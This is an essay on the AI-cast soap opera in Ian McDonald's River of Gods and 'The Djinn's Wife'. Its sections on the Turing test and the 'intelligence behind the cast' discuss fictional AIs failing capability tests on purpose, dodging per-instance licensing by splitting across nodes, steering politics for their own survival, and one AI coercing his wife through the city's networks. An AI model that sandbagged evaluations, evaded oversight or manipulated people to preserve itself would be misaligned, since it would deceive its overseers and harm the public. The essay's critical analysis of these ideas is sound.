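# Town and Country, the soap opera performed by artificial intelligences in Ian McDonald's River of Gods

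## The show, its world and Tal's work on it

*Town and Country* is a television soap opera in *River of Gods*, a science fiction novel by the British writer Ian McDonald, set in India in 2047. Its performers are artificial intelligences, which McDonald calls "aeais". Each aeai plays a character and also the invented actor behind that character, a celebrity whose marriages and quarrels fill the gossip magazines. A huge public follows both the characters and the actors.

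Simon & Schuster published the book in Britain in 2004, and Pyr, an American science fiction imprint, followed in March 2006. The book won the British Science Fiction Association's award for the best novel of 2004, which SF Encyclopedia's *McDonald, Ian* lists under 2005, the year of the ceremony. Locus' *Ian McDonald* (2006) also records nominations for the Hugo and the Arthur C. Clarke Award. McDonald returned to the same future in the story collection *Cyberabad Days* (2009), which includes "The Djinn's Wife", about the aeai diplomat A.J. Rao.

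### India in 2047

The action covers about three weeks around 15 August 2047, the hundredth anniversary of Indian independence. By then India has split into twelve "semi-independent" nations with a combined population of one and a half billion, according to Pyr's synopsis. SF Encyclopedia describes a loose confederation. The two states most important to the plot are Bharat, whose capital is Varanasi on the Ganges, and its upstream neighbour Awadh, whose capital is Delhi.

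Awadh and Bharat are close to war over water. The monsoon has failed for three years. In the opening chapter, reprinted in Worlds Without End's *River of Gods*, the Ganges at Varanasi is lower than a local gangster has ever seen it, and hawkers sell water by the bottle, the cup and the sip. Awadh has dammed what remains at Kunda Khadar. Meanwhile, Bharat is devoting a lot of labour to a new seat of government beside the old city, where the cultural centre, conference centre and telecom tower are all named after the ruling family, the Ranas.

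The prime minister, Sajida Rana, is less secure than her display of confidence suggests. In SFFWorld's *Interview with Ian McDonald*, McDonald describes her as an embattled leader who drifts into the water war to save her career and her government from a Hindu fundamentalist populist party. Her hold on power is already weak before anyone on the soap opera's staff enters the story.

### What the law lets an aeai be

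Aeais are present in every part of this society, and the law grades them by level. According to Green Man Review's *Ian McDonald's River of Gods*, the United States has banned any artificial intelligence above level 2.5, the level at which a program can seem human 75 percent of the time, and threatens trade sanctions against countries without similar limits. These rules are called the Hamilton Acts in the novel, though some reviewers write "Hamilton Laws".

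The limit is based on the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, without seeing either, and then has to say which is which. The machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell. Turing predicted that by the end of the century a machine would fool an average judge at least 30 percent of the time after five minutes of questions. The novel's 75 percent is much higher. If it means that judges pick the machine as the human three times out of four, a program at the legal limit is more convincing than the person it competes with.

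Reviewers disagree about where the legal limit falls. Shenoy (2016), in *What'll India look like in 2047?*, puts it at Level 3, while Green Man Review and a reader's review on LibraryCat put it at 2.5, which is better supported. The Level 3 figure probably comes from "Generation Three", the novel's term for a class of aeai far beyond human intelligence, since a law against Generation Three is easy to misremember as a law that starts at three. Strange Horizons puts this class at more than twenty thousand times the human baseline, though it is unclear what that figure measures, with an awareness spread over a global network. The exact number of the limit matters little, because Shenoy also ties it to the Turing test, so all three accounts place it at the point where a program begins to pass for a person.

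They also differ on who made the law. Grant (2006), in *A journey into India’s future*, attributes it to a United Nations decree, while Green Man Review describes an American statute that Washington imposes on other countries through threats. Both accounts could be true, and both put American pressure behind the law. The motives given for the law are harder to reconcile. Grant reports a fear that the machines will surpass their makers and perhaps destroy humanity. SF Encyclopedia describes a conservative America trying in vain to defend its old prerogatives while the states of the former India develop the technology beyond the permitted level.

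The Krishna Cops handle enforcement, and they call destroying an illegal aeai "excommunication". Mr Nandha, the one the novel follows, carries a weapon that can bring down both people and machines. He also commands his own aeais, named after gods including Ganesha, Kali and Indra, which Shenoy notes are more powerful than the ones he hunts. In a passage that a LibraryCat reader quotes, he arrives at a factory where a worker has run out in panic, shouting about a djinn. Nandha instead classes the thing inside with jokes, rumours, customs and nursery rhymes, as a pattern that copies itself from host to host, and does not consider that it might be somebody.

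McDonald says that the Krishna Cops hunt "unlicensed" aeais, which implies that others have licences. The aeai cast of Town and Country, the most popular programme in Bharat, performs openly every day, so on paper its members must fall below the legal limit, even though their job is to be convincing as people. This may be possible partly because viewers cannot question the performers as Turing's judge would. But the law has a worse gap, which the show's leading star points out to a journalist: a program clever enough to pass the test is also clever enough to fail it on purpose. If that is right, a level 2.5 licence certifies only that the aeai showed the examiner nothing above that level.

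### A soap opera with a second soap opera around it

*Town and Country* is a "soapi" in the novel's slang. It runs daily and, according to the review *River of Gods, by Ian McDonald*, has an audience of hundreds of millions. The blog review *River of Gods* (2014) compares it to *Neighbours* and *EastEnders*, the long-running Australian and British soaps, and calls it banal and humdrum in the way that wins such programmes a devoted following.

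The show matters more to people than that content would suggest. SFFWorld's *River of Gods by Ian McDonald* describes it as a measuring stick by which many of the characters judge and live their lives. In *Rich and Dazzling*, couchtomoon (2015) notes that it seems to play in the background of every strand of the plot, though the reader learns rather little about it. The novel moves between a gangster, a policeman, a politician, a scientist and several others who mostly do not know each other, and the programme is one of the few things they share. McDonald told SFFWorld that *Town and Country* is as much a character in the book as any of the humans, a status he otherwise gives only to the state of Bharat.

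Unlike *EastEnders*, the show has a second layer, which the novelist and blogger Cory Doctorow chose as his example of the book's inventiveness. In Boing Boing's *Ian McDonald's brilliant new novel, River of Gods* (June 2004), he describes how each aeai also plays the actor who plays its character, in a "meta-soap" whose squabbles, indiscretions and marriages supply the soapi magazines.

The show's leading star, the number one soap actor in Bharat according to Shenoy, has three layers. The first is a program, which falls under the Hamilton Acts like any other. The program performs a celebrity, who has a career and a public and receives journalists, and the celebrity performs a part in the daily episodes. Television viewers see the part and readers of soapi magazines see the celebrity, but neither group sees the program, or at least not as a program.

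With a human cast, the middle level of this arrangement, the actors' own lives, would be real. An actor in *EastEnders* has a body and goes home after work, and a newspaper story about the actor's marriage can be right or wrong about a real marriage. The stars of *Town and Country* have no real lives for such a story to be right or wrong about. If two of them marry in the magazines in the same week that their characters separate on screen, the wedding and the separation are both fictional episodes, and they differ only in where the public follows them.

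It is no secret in Bharat that the cast is software, since the star talks openly to a reporter about what aeais can and cannot do. The public reads the gossip anyway. In the SFFWorld interview, McDonald explains that the gossip-column world outside the soap is as important as the soap itself. A producer who only replaced the human actors with aeais would therefore lose half of what the audience came for.

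McDonald was in a position to know this, because at the time of the Locus interview he was head of development for a television production company. He also told Locus that, while collecting material on India, he learned that call centres there gave their workers British names and showed them old episodes of *EastEnders* and *Coronation Street* so that they could chat with customers on hold. "That's where the future is going," he thought. He presents the story as part of the novel's origin and does not link it specifically to *Town and Country*, but it clearly resembles the show. A worker in India plays an invented British person for the length of a phone call, using a soap opera for small talk.

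### Tal

People still work on the show, and one of them, Tal, is among the novel's main characters. Shenoy and Pyr's synopsis both call Tal a set designer. Green Man Review calls Tal a computer programmer and effects designer, which is probably the same job. McDonald describes the programme as computer-generated, so its sets have to be made in software, as its cast is, and whoever designs a set also builds it as a digital effect. Software has taken over the acting, traditionally the most visible and best-paid human work in television, but a person still designs the sets.

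Tal is a "nute", someone who has given up gender altogether. The pronoun is "yt", with the possessive "yts". Surgeons remove the genitals and every other outward sign of sex, and further procedures rewire the neural pathways that went with the earlier gender. McDonald jokes in the SFFWorld interview about a new third sex "that doesn't do sex", but according to one LibraryCat reader, nutes have buds under the skin of the forearm that take over the erotic functions of the parts they have lost. Another reader there traces the idea to medical tourism, in which Indian doctors with first-world training treat foreigners at lower prices. McDonald extends that trade forty years into the future and adds the nute procedures to it.

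The novel explains how Tal came to have this body but not why. The 2014 blog review *River of Gods* treats this omission as respectful, because so private a decision is none of the reader's business. It also reports that some characters treat Tal as a freak while others treat yt as an ordinary colleague or neighbour, and that the book never seems to endorse the first attitude. The reviewer thinks yts nature is necessary to the plot but does not feel like a mere device. The reviewer also admits to looking in from outside and having no idea how a reader who is not cisgender would take the character, which is a fair caution given what later happens to Tal in the plot.

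### The trap for Shaheen Badoor Khan

Khan is private secretary to Sajida Rana and, in Shenoy's phrase, the brains behind her government. He is also the only Muslim in it, in a state where a Hindu fundamentalist movement is gaining ground. The movement's leader, N.K. Jivanjee, whose own identity later comes into question in the novel, exploits the anger over the drought by parading through the country on an enormous temple chariot. He wants to bring the government down, and Shenoy describes Khan as the one person standing in the way.

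Khan, who has been married for many years, secretly falls for Tal and, according to one LibraryCat reader, pursues yt desperately. The two begin a relationship. Tal considers it a private matter, but Jivanjee's side uses it as a means of removing Khan, making Tal the bait in a conspiracy that yt knows nothing about.

To make the affair public, the conspirators use Najia Askarzadah, a young Swedish-Afghan journalist who badly wants to be present when history happens. Jivanjee feeds her damaging information about the government, and she takes it for the story of her career. Shenoy calls her an unwitting pawn. The lover and the reporter do the most to ruin Khan, and neither knows whose plan they are serving. McDonald told SFFWorld that conspiracies only succeed if it is very hard for any one person to see the whole, and that this is one of his reasons for splitting the story among so many points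 of view.

The scandal ends Khan's career as an adviser and leads to Sajida Rana's assassination and the fall of her government. The affair suits Khan's enemies well because it ties a prime minister whose rivals accuse her of weakness in defending Hindu interests to a Muslim and a nute, members of two minorities that many of her voters already distrust. Strange Horizons makes a similar point about the book's politics in general, where the plotters tear Varanasi apart largely by playing on religious intolerance. One LibraryCat reader, who knows Hindi and has spent time in India, objects that the book's India, where people hate Muslims and a fundamentalist party poses so large a threat, does not match their experience of the country.

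In the novel, the crowds respond as the plotters would want. Riots spread across Varanasi, and mobs go after Muslims and anyone who has altered their sex. Some people in the city had treated Tal as a colleague and others as a freak. After the scandal, yt and every other nute in the city become targets because of a relationship the rioters know only from the news.

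## How the artificial actors come to look like persons

Early in the novel, before the Khan scandal, Najia Askarzadah interviews an aeai from the cast of *Town and Country*. The aeai uses what looks like a routine celebrity interview to argue about what it is. Strange Horizons quotes an aeai avatar telling Najia that it is made of memory. Shenoy attributes a remark about the Turing test to Bharat's number one soap actor, also speaking to Najia. The two reviewers are almost certainly describing the same star in the same conversation.

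### "I am made of memory"

Having told Najia what it is made of, the star asks her how that differs from her own identity. The question only works as a challenge if several other things are true, and with those filled in the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Najia's memories make her the person she is.
2. The star is made of memories too.
3. Nothing else about Najia, such as her body or her parents, matters to her being a person.
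4. So the star is a person in the same sense as Najia.

The first premise goes back at least to John Locke, who argued in 1694 that someone today is the same person as someone in the past if she can remember that person's thoughts and actions as her own. On his view, her body can have changed completely. This theory suits a program, which has no body.

However, Locke was asking when a person at one time is the same person as someone at another time, which assumes that there are persons to compare. In his view, a person is something that thinks, reasons and can consider itself as itself. Memory alone is not enough for that, since a diary and the archive of old *Town and Country* episodes both hold many memories and neither is a person. The star has to remember things, not merely contain records of them, and the second premise assumes that it does.

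It is also unclear which memories the star means. The celebrity "remembers" a career and perhaps one or two marriages that happened only in the soapi magazines. People have false memories too, though rarely of a whole life. The program behind the celebrity presumably also has some true memories, such as a record of yesterday's episode.

Software can also be copied. If an engineer duplicates the star with every memory intact, the two resulting stars have an equal claim to be the one Najia interviewed, but they cannot both be that individual. So having all of an individual's memories is not enough to be that individual. The problem is practical in this world, where the diplomat A.J. Rao runs as many selves at once.

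Najia herself is also a problem for the first premise. Late in the novel an aeai shows her a childhood that she has suppressed. If her memories make her who she is, it is hard to see why a childhood she cannot recall should count as hers, yet McDonald plainly treats it as hers. A defender of the premise could reply that the suppressed memories are still stored in her mind, and that this is enough. But then stored records count as memory whether or not anyone can recall them, so the diary again counts as memory.

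"I am made of memory," then, does not establish that the star is a person. But Najia can no longer cite her memories as what sets her apart from a program without explaining what is different about the way she has them.

### Failing the test on purpose

The star's other argument is its remark that an aeai able to pass a Turing test is "smart enough to know to fail it". Spelled out:

1. To pass as human, an aeai must predict which answers a judge will take for a person's and which for a machine's.
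2. An aeai that can predict this can give the machine's answers whenever it chooses.
3. The Krishna Cops destroy aeais that are able to pass.
4. An aeai that is able to pass knows this and prefers to survive.
5. So any aeai that is able to pass will fail.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. The fourth is weaker, because an aeai could be clever in conversation without knowing about the Hamilton Acts or wanting to go on existing. The star's sentence mentions only knowledge. One reader on LibraryCat paraphrases it as knowing when failure is in the aeai's interest, which adds the missing motive. So "any" is too strong. But the law still has a problem if only some capable aeais hide, since those are likely to be the ones lawmakers feared most.

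Passing such a test is good evidence of ability, since it is difficult to imitate a person by accident, but failing proves little, because a capable program can fail on purpose. The examiners will therefore catch programs that are careless, ignorant of the rules or indifferent to their own destruction. After some years, most of the illegal aeais still at large will be good at hiding, and a fall in excommunications could mean either that fewer illegal aeais exist or that the examiners can no longer find them.

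Psychologists face a similar problem with people who fake memory loss, and can catch some of them by asking a long series of questions with two possible answers each. Someone who remembers nothing will get about half right by guessing, so someone who gets only a fifth right must know the answers and be avoiding them. The test catches clumsy fakers, but an aeai that understood it would aim to get half the answers right.

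Evidence from outside the examination room would be more useful, such as what hardware a program occupies and where its money goes. A reader named Michael notes on the Goodreads page *River of Gods* that the novel's advanced aeais invest heavily in a company that is trying to open a gateway to another universe. Tracing those investments might have exposed them sooner than an examination.

Najia does nothing with the remark. Shenoy says that Najia misses its significance, although readers will later see why it matters.

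### The intelligence behind the cast

Vector (2006), the critical journal of the British Science Fiction Association, states outright that the show and all its players, including the star, turn out to belong to a single superintelligent aeai. Most reviewers only hint at this. The aeai uses the show and its players to find out how human beings make stories of their lives.

A soap opera suits that purpose. The aeai can stage a betrayal and find out within a day whether hundreds of millions of people forgive it. In the meta-soap, it can present a similar betrayal to the same public as real life and compare the reactions. McDonald's reviewers do not describe the method in this detail, but something like it would explain why an intelligence so far beyond the human level would bother with a programme about marriages and quarrels.

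The discovery also exposes a gap in the law that the star did not mention. Strange Horizons describes Generation Three aeais as "legions of nodes acting in concert", in contrast to a human's single point of perception. A judge who questions the star is questioning one node. Without failing on purpose, each member of the cast could score under the legal limit and receive a licence, while the cast as a whole was far above it. The Hamilton Acts grade aeais one at a time, which works only if the examiner can tell where one aeai stops and the next begins.

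Najia learns something of what this intelligence wants when it shows her the childhood she has suppressed. Looking back on the experience in a passage that Strange Horizons quotes from near the end of the novel, she decides that the aeai was curious, rather than cruel or playing for time. She thinks of it as "a djinn made of stories" that wanted to understand something outside its own craft, something "it could believe it had not made up itself".

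The djinn is described here as made of stories, not of memory as the star was in the interview. Unlike a story, a memory is supposed to be of something that happened. The aeai has written every marriage in its world, on screen and off, and can hardly be surprised by any of them, but it did not write Najia's childhood.

The aeai's desire for a drama it did not invent is better evidence of a person than anything in the interview. To have that desire, it must distinguish between what it invented and what is true regardless, and be able to wonder which a given thing is. This ability, which a diary lacks, comes quite close to Locke's requirement that a person be able to consider itself as itself.

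But the passage reports Najia's opinion. McDonald writes that she "thinks now she knows" why the aeai acted as it did, and she has already missed the point of one conversation with this cast. The aeai may have had a less touching reason. A system that has to produce a drama every day for an enormous audience needs fresh material, and would look for it whether or not it felt any real curiosity. In the plot, the intelligence does exist, control the show and take an interest in Najia's past, but McDonald leaves the reader to judge whether she is right about the reason for that interest.

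Najia likes drama too, and wanted her life to be more like a story. In a passage that a LibraryCat reader copies out, she admits to loving the way dangerous events look like an action film, then calls this a delusion. Life is not drama, she tells herself, and its apparent plot twists are "coincidence, or conspiracy". In her case it was conspiracy, by an aeai that had only stories and wanted part of her life. She has to consider whether it was being cruel, which suggests that the part it took was painful. The aeai pried into her private life much as readers of soapi magazines pry into the stars' every week. The readers do no harm because the stars, unlike Najia, have no private lives.

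### Is N.K. Jivanjee a character?

The aeai behind the soap opera may also be shaping the novel's politics. Jivanjee, the Hindu fundamentalist leader who feeds Najia her story, is very probably a character played by an aeai, although no reviewer quite says so. Shenoy calls him a man, but in an article that promises not to spoil the plot. One LibraryCat reader wonders whether Jivanjee is manipulating everyone else, or whether a mysterious company called Odeco is. The blog review *2004 BSFA* (2011) finds hints that powerful aeais are manipulating all the human characters. Michael, on Goodreads, comes closest, saying that the aeais use virtual avatars to influence politics in favour of their own survival. Jivanjee is the obvious candidate for such an avatar, and the soap's aeai is the obvious suspect for playing him because it has long practice at inventing public figures.

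The aeais' motive for bringing down Sajida Rana is clear enough. Vector describes the Generation Three aeais as seeking refuge in the data havens of Bharat, so who governs there matters a great deal to them. According to Michael, the government in power means to exterminate them in line with international law. Her fall would at least give them more time.

A politician like Jivanjee is not so different from a soapi celebrity. Most of his followers will never meet him. They know him from speeches, interviews and news reports, and the cast of *Town and Country* already produces a steady supply of such material for people who do not exist. A program cannot ride on the great temple chariot, but a procession of real people can go ahead without its leader as long as they believe they have one. Najia makes him more credible because she is a real journalist reporting under her own byline.

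A politician's power consists largely in other people's willingness to act on what he says. Fictional presidents have no power because nobody outside the film takes their orders, but the people of Varanasi can be willing to act on Jivanjee's words without knowing who writes them. Even if he is an invention, the riots, the assassination and the fall of the government are as real as anything else in the novel.

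Other performers from the show also work outside it. A.J. Rao is a diplomat, and Zeno Agency's *India 2047* lists a companion story, "Jasbir and Sujay Go Shaadi", in which a soap-star aeai serves as a matchmaker. But if Jivanjee belongs to the soap's intelligence, then that intelligence used Tal, who designs the show's sets, as bait and helped turn a mob on yt. This conflicts with Najia's touching picture of a djinn that only wants to understand. The djinn could still be a person, since persons do such things, but anyone who regards it as one should also be prepared to hold it responsible for the people killed in the pogrom.

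### Which of them is the person?

The on-screen character is the easiest to rule out as a person. A character in a daily soap has only the thoughts the script provides, and none between episodes, whether a human or an AI plays the part.

The "actor" is a harder case because it answers a journalist's questions, argues, and says things she does not expect. Viewers know that the actors are artificial, though it makes little difference to them. Sarah Chorn, in a guest review for Fantasy Literature, writes instead that nobody seems to notice that the entertainers are virtual constructs. The viewers' attitude does not settle whether the actors are persons, since people have wept over characters in novels for centuries without making them persons.

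Vector calls the players tools, but a tool can also be a person. Vector says the same of Aj, the young woman who can see into strangers' lives and bring robots to a halt, whom aeais used to try to understand humanity. Aj is also a girl looking for her parents, and it would be strange to conclude that she is nobody because something larger was using her. It would count against the star if it were only a tool, with no view of things separate from that of the intelligence behind it, but the interview is too short to show whether it has one.

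The intelligence itself has the strongest claim to be an agent. It has plans involving the whole cast, it protects itself, and it wants something it does not have. But it is an awkward candidate for a person, because a person ordinarily has one point of view and the intelligence has a great many. When the star said "I" to Najia, the word could have referred to the celebrity, the program playing the celebrity, or the larger intelligence that program was part of.

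Hindu philosophy offers a way to avoid the choice. Irenees' *Happy Birthday, India!* reports that the novel's main AI calls itself Brahman, the single reality that underlies everything. In the Advaita school, separate selves are only appearances of that reality. McDonald presumably has the doctrine in mind, since the title of one part of the book means roughly "being, consciousness, the one Brahman". Under this doctrine, the show's actors would be appearances of the intelligence behind them. But the novel has several Generation Three aeais, and the one that takes this name may not be the one behind *Town and Country*. The doctrine also covers human beings, so it would put Najia in the same position as the star and would not settle which of them is a person in the everyday sense.

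Mark Teppo's review in Strange Horizons is the fullest critical discussion of these matters, and he deliberately leaves them open. He takes the book's central question to be who makes the maker, and finds many possible answers. Starting from the star's remark about memory, he asks whether the aeais might be "alive" because of the wealth of memory they hold, and he asks the same of India as it nears its hundredth birthday. He even suggests that McDonald's whole world may be nothing more than a soap opera. The comparison with India is meant to enlarge the idea about memory, but it seems to me to weaken it, because a nation has more memory than any of its citizens and hardly anyone thinks that this makes it another person.

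Teppo is less neutral about Mr Nandha, calling the Krishna Cop a non-believer who fails to acknowledge the sacred nature of what he hunts. Nandha thinks an aeai is a pattern that copies itself as a rumour does. This is the only outright denial of personhood in the book, and it deserves a better answer than that he lacks reverence. His description leaves too much out, because an aeai, unlike a rumour, can wonder whether it made something up.

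Anders Monsen makes a different complaint in his 2007 review of *River of Gods* for the Libertarian Futurist Society's newsletter. He observes that McDonald makes much of the idea that aeais will not think like humans, yet writes aeais that behave just like humans, or like the gods and monsters that humans have invented in their own image. On this view, the aeais resemble persons because McDonald wrote them the way novelists write human characters.

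McDonald can defend making the soap's intelligence sound human, since something that grew out of a soap opera and learned about the world from human stories could be expected to sound that way. But an aeai with that history would sound human whether or not it was conscious, so its speeches about memory and its apparent curiosity are weaker evidence of consciousness than they first seemed. Michael had the opposite impression from Monsen, and found the aeais' lives inscrutable and hidden. Both could be right, since the aeais talk like people but McDonald shows very little of what happens inside them.

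The publisher's description lists nine people whose stories make up the book, and adds Aj, but no aeai is among them. McDonald could have told readers what an aeai feels, as a novelist can with any character. A chapter from the djinn's point of view would have settled that the djinn was a person in *River of Gods*, but it would not have been evidence about any machine outside the book. The novel can still test arguments by supplying cases. The suppressed childhood tests the claim about memory, and the cast of nodes tests a law that examines aeais one at a time.

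*Crossing the Border* (Banerjee, 2016), the main scholarly article on these books, is about McDonald's India, not his aeais. Banerjee defends McDonald's empathetic approach to another culture but concedes that it has flaws. Indian readers can check the accuracy of that portrayal, as the LibraryCat reader who found the novel's India "unsettling" did. When McDonald published his portrait of an artificial mind in 2004, no such mind existed that could correct it.

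## A.J. Rao and the show in "The Djinn's Wife"

In "The Djinn's Wife", Esha, a dancer in Delhi, marries A.J. Rao, an aeai who works as a diplomat and also performs in *Town and Country*. The American magazine *Asimov's Science Fiction* published McDonald's story in July 2006. It won the 2007 Hugo Award for best novelette (a story of 7,500 to 17,500 words) and the British Science Fiction Association's award for short fiction. Worlds Without End's *The Djinn's Wife* lists three anthologies that reprinted it, besides McDonald's own *Cyberabad Days*.

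### Esha and her husband

The story takes place in Awadh in the weeks and months before *River of Gods*. Wrong Questions' *The 2007 Hugo Award* (2007), a blog review of that year's shortlist, explains that after years of drought, Awadh is preparing to build a dam on the Ganges that will cut off Bharat's water. To win American support for the project, it plans to outlaw artificial intelligences at least as complex as human beings.

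Esha grew up in the slums, and only her talent and ambition keep her from going back. She has had to please people all her life, as a dancer and as a possible bride, and Wrong Questions describes her as brittle and angry as a result. When Rao begins to court her, she sees a way out of the struggle. She becomes the first human to marry an aeai, according to Gizmodo's *“Cyberabad Days” Blasts Into India's High Tech Future*.

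Esha cannot touch her husband, Rao. Gizmodo reports that he reaches inside her brain instead, and that their sex life consists of what he does there. Some summaries of the story describe him as embodied in a swarm of nanobots, which is misleading because a swarm would be a body of sorts, in one place, that she could touch. A swarm might give him a temporary shape, but he would not be inside it the way a person is inside a body.

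Rao can also reach Esha through anything in Delhi connected to a network, and when they fight he turns the whole city against her. She can't get away from him by walking out of the house, as she could with a human husband, because he can reach her in the streets too.

Reviewers disagree somewhat about why the marriage fails. Wrong Questions says that Esha discovers she has "opted out of humanity", and that she can no longer live with Rao once she sees how inhuman he is. It compares the story to Bluebeard, the folk tale of a woman who marries a rich stranger and finds the bodies of his earlier wives. Vector puts more weight on resistance to change and on how far Esha is willing to live with the aeais around her. But a man who used a city to frighten his wife would get most of the blame for what followed, and Rao's being software is a poor reason to blame Esha instead.

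Awadh then signs the Hamilton Acts, and Rao, who had been living openly in Delhi, immediately becomes a rogue. Vector first describes the couple as pulled apart, then corrects this to "driven" apart, since the state has intervened in a marriage that was already in trouble. The story ends with Awadh and Bharat on the brink of war over the water.

The reader learns only at the end that the narrator is Esha's daughter, born in the mountains of Ladakh, "far from the heat of the djinns". By the time she tells the story, the high-level aeais have all left for another universe, and Rao has gone with them unless the Krishna Cops found him first.

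In the last sentence she feels "the warm sweet breath of djinns", and there are whispers in her head. Steelypips' *2007 Hugo Award Nominees*, another blog review, takes this to mean that the daughter is about to begin her own romance with an aeai. A commenter, Niall, replies that the aeais left so that humans could not reach them, so these djinns must be the figurative ones of old Delhi and the whispers her own imagination. His reading fits the novel better. The blogger, who had not read *River of Gods*, points to the daughter's remark that the voice seems to come from "another universe entirely", which does sound like where the aeais went.

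### How the soap opera comes into it

Rao's role in *Town and Country* is the plainest link between the show and the marriage. Wrong Questions calls him a "diplomat and soap opera star", and Vector calls him a player in the show. Both reviewers present him as an actor as well as a diplomat.

The show also affects how the daughter tells the story. She says at the start that she will tell it like a Sufi legend, a tale from the *Mahabharata*, or "even a tivi soap opera". Vector thinks the marriage seems larger than life partly because she is used to seeing life as soap. The couple meet, court, have the wedding of the season and part, in the order a viewer would expect. Niall notices that she repeatedly defends a detail by saying it had to happen that way because stories are like that. He concludes that she has embellished her mother's life or altered parts of it.

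The marriage of a *Town and Country* performer has therefore reached the public as a soap opera again. Unlike the weddings in the meta-soap, Esha's marriage did happen within McDonald's fiction, but the narrator would embellish a scene to suit the genre, which makes it hard to know what the marriage was like.

A third link is possible but much less certain. If all the show's players belong to the superintelligent aeai behind it, Rao should too. Courting Esha would then have given that intelligence something its own scripts could not, a love story in which one partner was unscripted. Vector raises this suspicion but says only that the amount of stage management is "an open question". The show stays in the background of the story itself, and Rao may have courted Esha simply because he wanted to marry her.

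Readers who haven't read *River of Gods* can follow the marriage but have no reason to wonder who arranged it. Dan Hartland, reviewing the collection for Strange Horizons, says nobody needs to read the novel first, while Vector says the story cannot be fully decoded without it.

### A diplomat among soap stars

The other stars of *Town and Country* appear to work for a television company but turn out to belong to the intelligence behind the show. Rao is also a diplomat, so he has an additional employer, almost certainly the government of Bharat. The show is Bharat's most popular programme, and Awadh would be an odd state for him to represent because it is about to outlaw artificial intelligences like him. He is posted to Delhi during a dispute over the Ganges, so the water must be a large part of his work.

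He also has a personal stake in that dispute. Awadh is giving up its aeais in exchange for American support for the dam, so a settlement that made this support unnecessary might also remove the reason for the ban. If he also belongs to the soap's intelligence, Bharat has sent a representative who must consider a third party's interests. Those interests only partly overlap with Bharat's, because Bharat needs water while the aeais need somewhere to run.

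The other stars perform even off screen. Rao presumably has a character in the show too, but his work and his marriage both involve people outside the cast. A government can hold him to what he says in a negotiation, and Esha can be happy or miserable with him. He might be playing a husband just as the other stars play celebrities, but Esha would still be married to that performance, and it could hurt her.

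Both Rao and the soap's stars can be in many places at once, but this matters more in a husband. Viewers do not mind if the program behind a favourite actor is giving forty interviews at the same moment, but a wife might mind that the husband listening to her is also at work in several committee rooms. He could fairly answer that she has the full attention of one of him. The others are also him, though, and they are present all over Delhi when he is angry.

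The law treats Rao differently from the rest of the cast. Awadh's new limit is level 2.8, at which, according to Vector, a program is indistinguishable from a human 95 percent of the time. Green Man Review puts the American ban at level 2.5, or 75 percent. The two figures fit on a single scale, so Awadh may have received slightly easier terms, or one reviewer may have misremembered. Either way, Rao must be above 2.8, because the signing of the Acts made him a rogue. This conflicts with his place in the cast of *Town and Country*, whose members are supposed to be under the legal limit.

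Bharat may enforce its rules less strictly, which would explain why advanced aeais want to live there. A smaller part of Rao, below the limit, may play his role in the show. Or he may have failed an examination on purpose, a tactic the show's leading star described to Najia.

Giving machine-like answers will not help Rao in Delhi. That trick works for an aeai that nobody has had reason to notice, but Rao has represented a government and courted and married a woman in full view of the city. Whatever he told the Krishna Cops, they would still have evidence of his abilities, including the wedding photographs.

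### Whether the audience's acceptance protects him

People in Delhi seem to take the marriage rather well. It is the wedding of the season, and the soap opera is probably part of the reason. Its viewers have followed the marriages of artificial actors for years, so a bridegroom like Rao is familiar to them, although a human bride is new.

Esha's family is less welcoming. An elderly relative tells her that marrying Rao is "like marrying a Muslim, or even a Christian", and also that he is "not a real person". The relative is objecting to Rao as a man from the wrong community while also denying that he is a man. Someone convinced that he wasn't a person would have little reason to object to his community, so the relative may be less sure of this than they sound.

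Rao, an artificial intelligence, gets a celebrity wedding, while in the novel the news of Khan's affair with Tal, who is human, sets off riots. The cases differ in other ways, since Khan was already married and his enemies chose how the story came out. But the soap had also accustomed its audience to a romance like Rao's, and apparently not to one like Tal's.

Rao's popularity and marriage do not protect him once Awadh signs the Hamilton Acts, which restrict programs according to their intelligence. His public has accepted him as a celebrity, and most of them have never had to think about the software behind him, which is what the law regulates. Awadh's government signs to please Washington, and its decision does not depend on what viewers in Delhi feel about him.

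The same law affects other aeais in "The Little Goddess", another story in *Cyberabad Days*. A young woman once worshipped as a living goddess in Nepal smuggles illegal aeais across the country inside her head. Gizmodo says her unusual neurology suits her to the work. When Awadh signs the law, she becomes a fugitive too. Rao might have escaped in a similar way if he had found someone willing to carry him.

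### The show in the rest of *Cyberabad Days*

*Town and Country* comes up in nearly every story in the collection, usually as something people watch or talk about. Its audience extends beyond Bharat. Outlook India's *Cyberabad Days* says that aeai-made soap operas entertain the whole planet, though it credits them to Awadh's television industry, perhaps confusing Awadh with Bharat.

"An Eligible Boy" gives soap performers the largest part after "The Djinn's Wife". It is evidently the story listed as "Jasbir and Sujay go Shaadi" (*shaadi* is Hindi for "wedding") in Apple Books' *Cyberabad Days*. Parents have used genetic technology to have sons, and men in Delhi now outnumber women by four to one. Jasbir, a long-time bachelor, gets help from an aeai belonging to his flatmate Sujay, a programmer. The aeai is a blend of charming soapi stars and trains Jasbir to be the kind of man women want.

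In this story Jasbir, a human suitor, takes lessons from a program that learned to act like one for the show, so any woman he charms will be responding partly to a soap opera. The aeai also has plans for Jasbir that he knows nothing about. It is at least the second performer of this kind, after the intelligence behind the show, to want something from the people it entertains.

### Reception

The story won awards but divided reviewers. Tangent's *Hugo and I Go* praised it as a "sumptuous" tale of obsession and possession with every element of a paranormal romance, steeped in India's religion, culture and politics, though the reviewer voted for another nominee, Geoff Ryman's "Pol Pot's Beautiful Daughter". Wrong Questions, which had found "The Little Goddess" too much like a repeat of the novel, thought "The Djinn's Wife" was just as beautifully written and added something new. John DeNardo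 at SF Signal found the story lacklustre.

The most specific complaints are about Esha. Orzel, in *Hugo Nominees*, enjoyed the atmosphere and some of the set pieces but thought Esha acts mostly because the author needs something to happen. The Steelypips reviewer was harsher, and saw characters doing stupid things that conform to gender stereotypes. The story reminded her of the *One Thousand and One Nights*, which she had given up reading because of its treatment of women. She also doubted that the narrator could know everything the story describes.

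The narrator does not know everything and makes some of the story up, which is a good answer to the last objection. It also partly answers Orzel's complaint, because a daughter who thinks in soap plots would naturally have her mother do whatever the plot required. But this answer is a little too convenient, because it could excuse almost any weakness in the writing. Esha's background is a better defence. She is afraid of falling back into poverty and is used to pleasing whoever can keep her out of it, so she has an obvious reason to marry a famous diplomat without asking too closely what he is.

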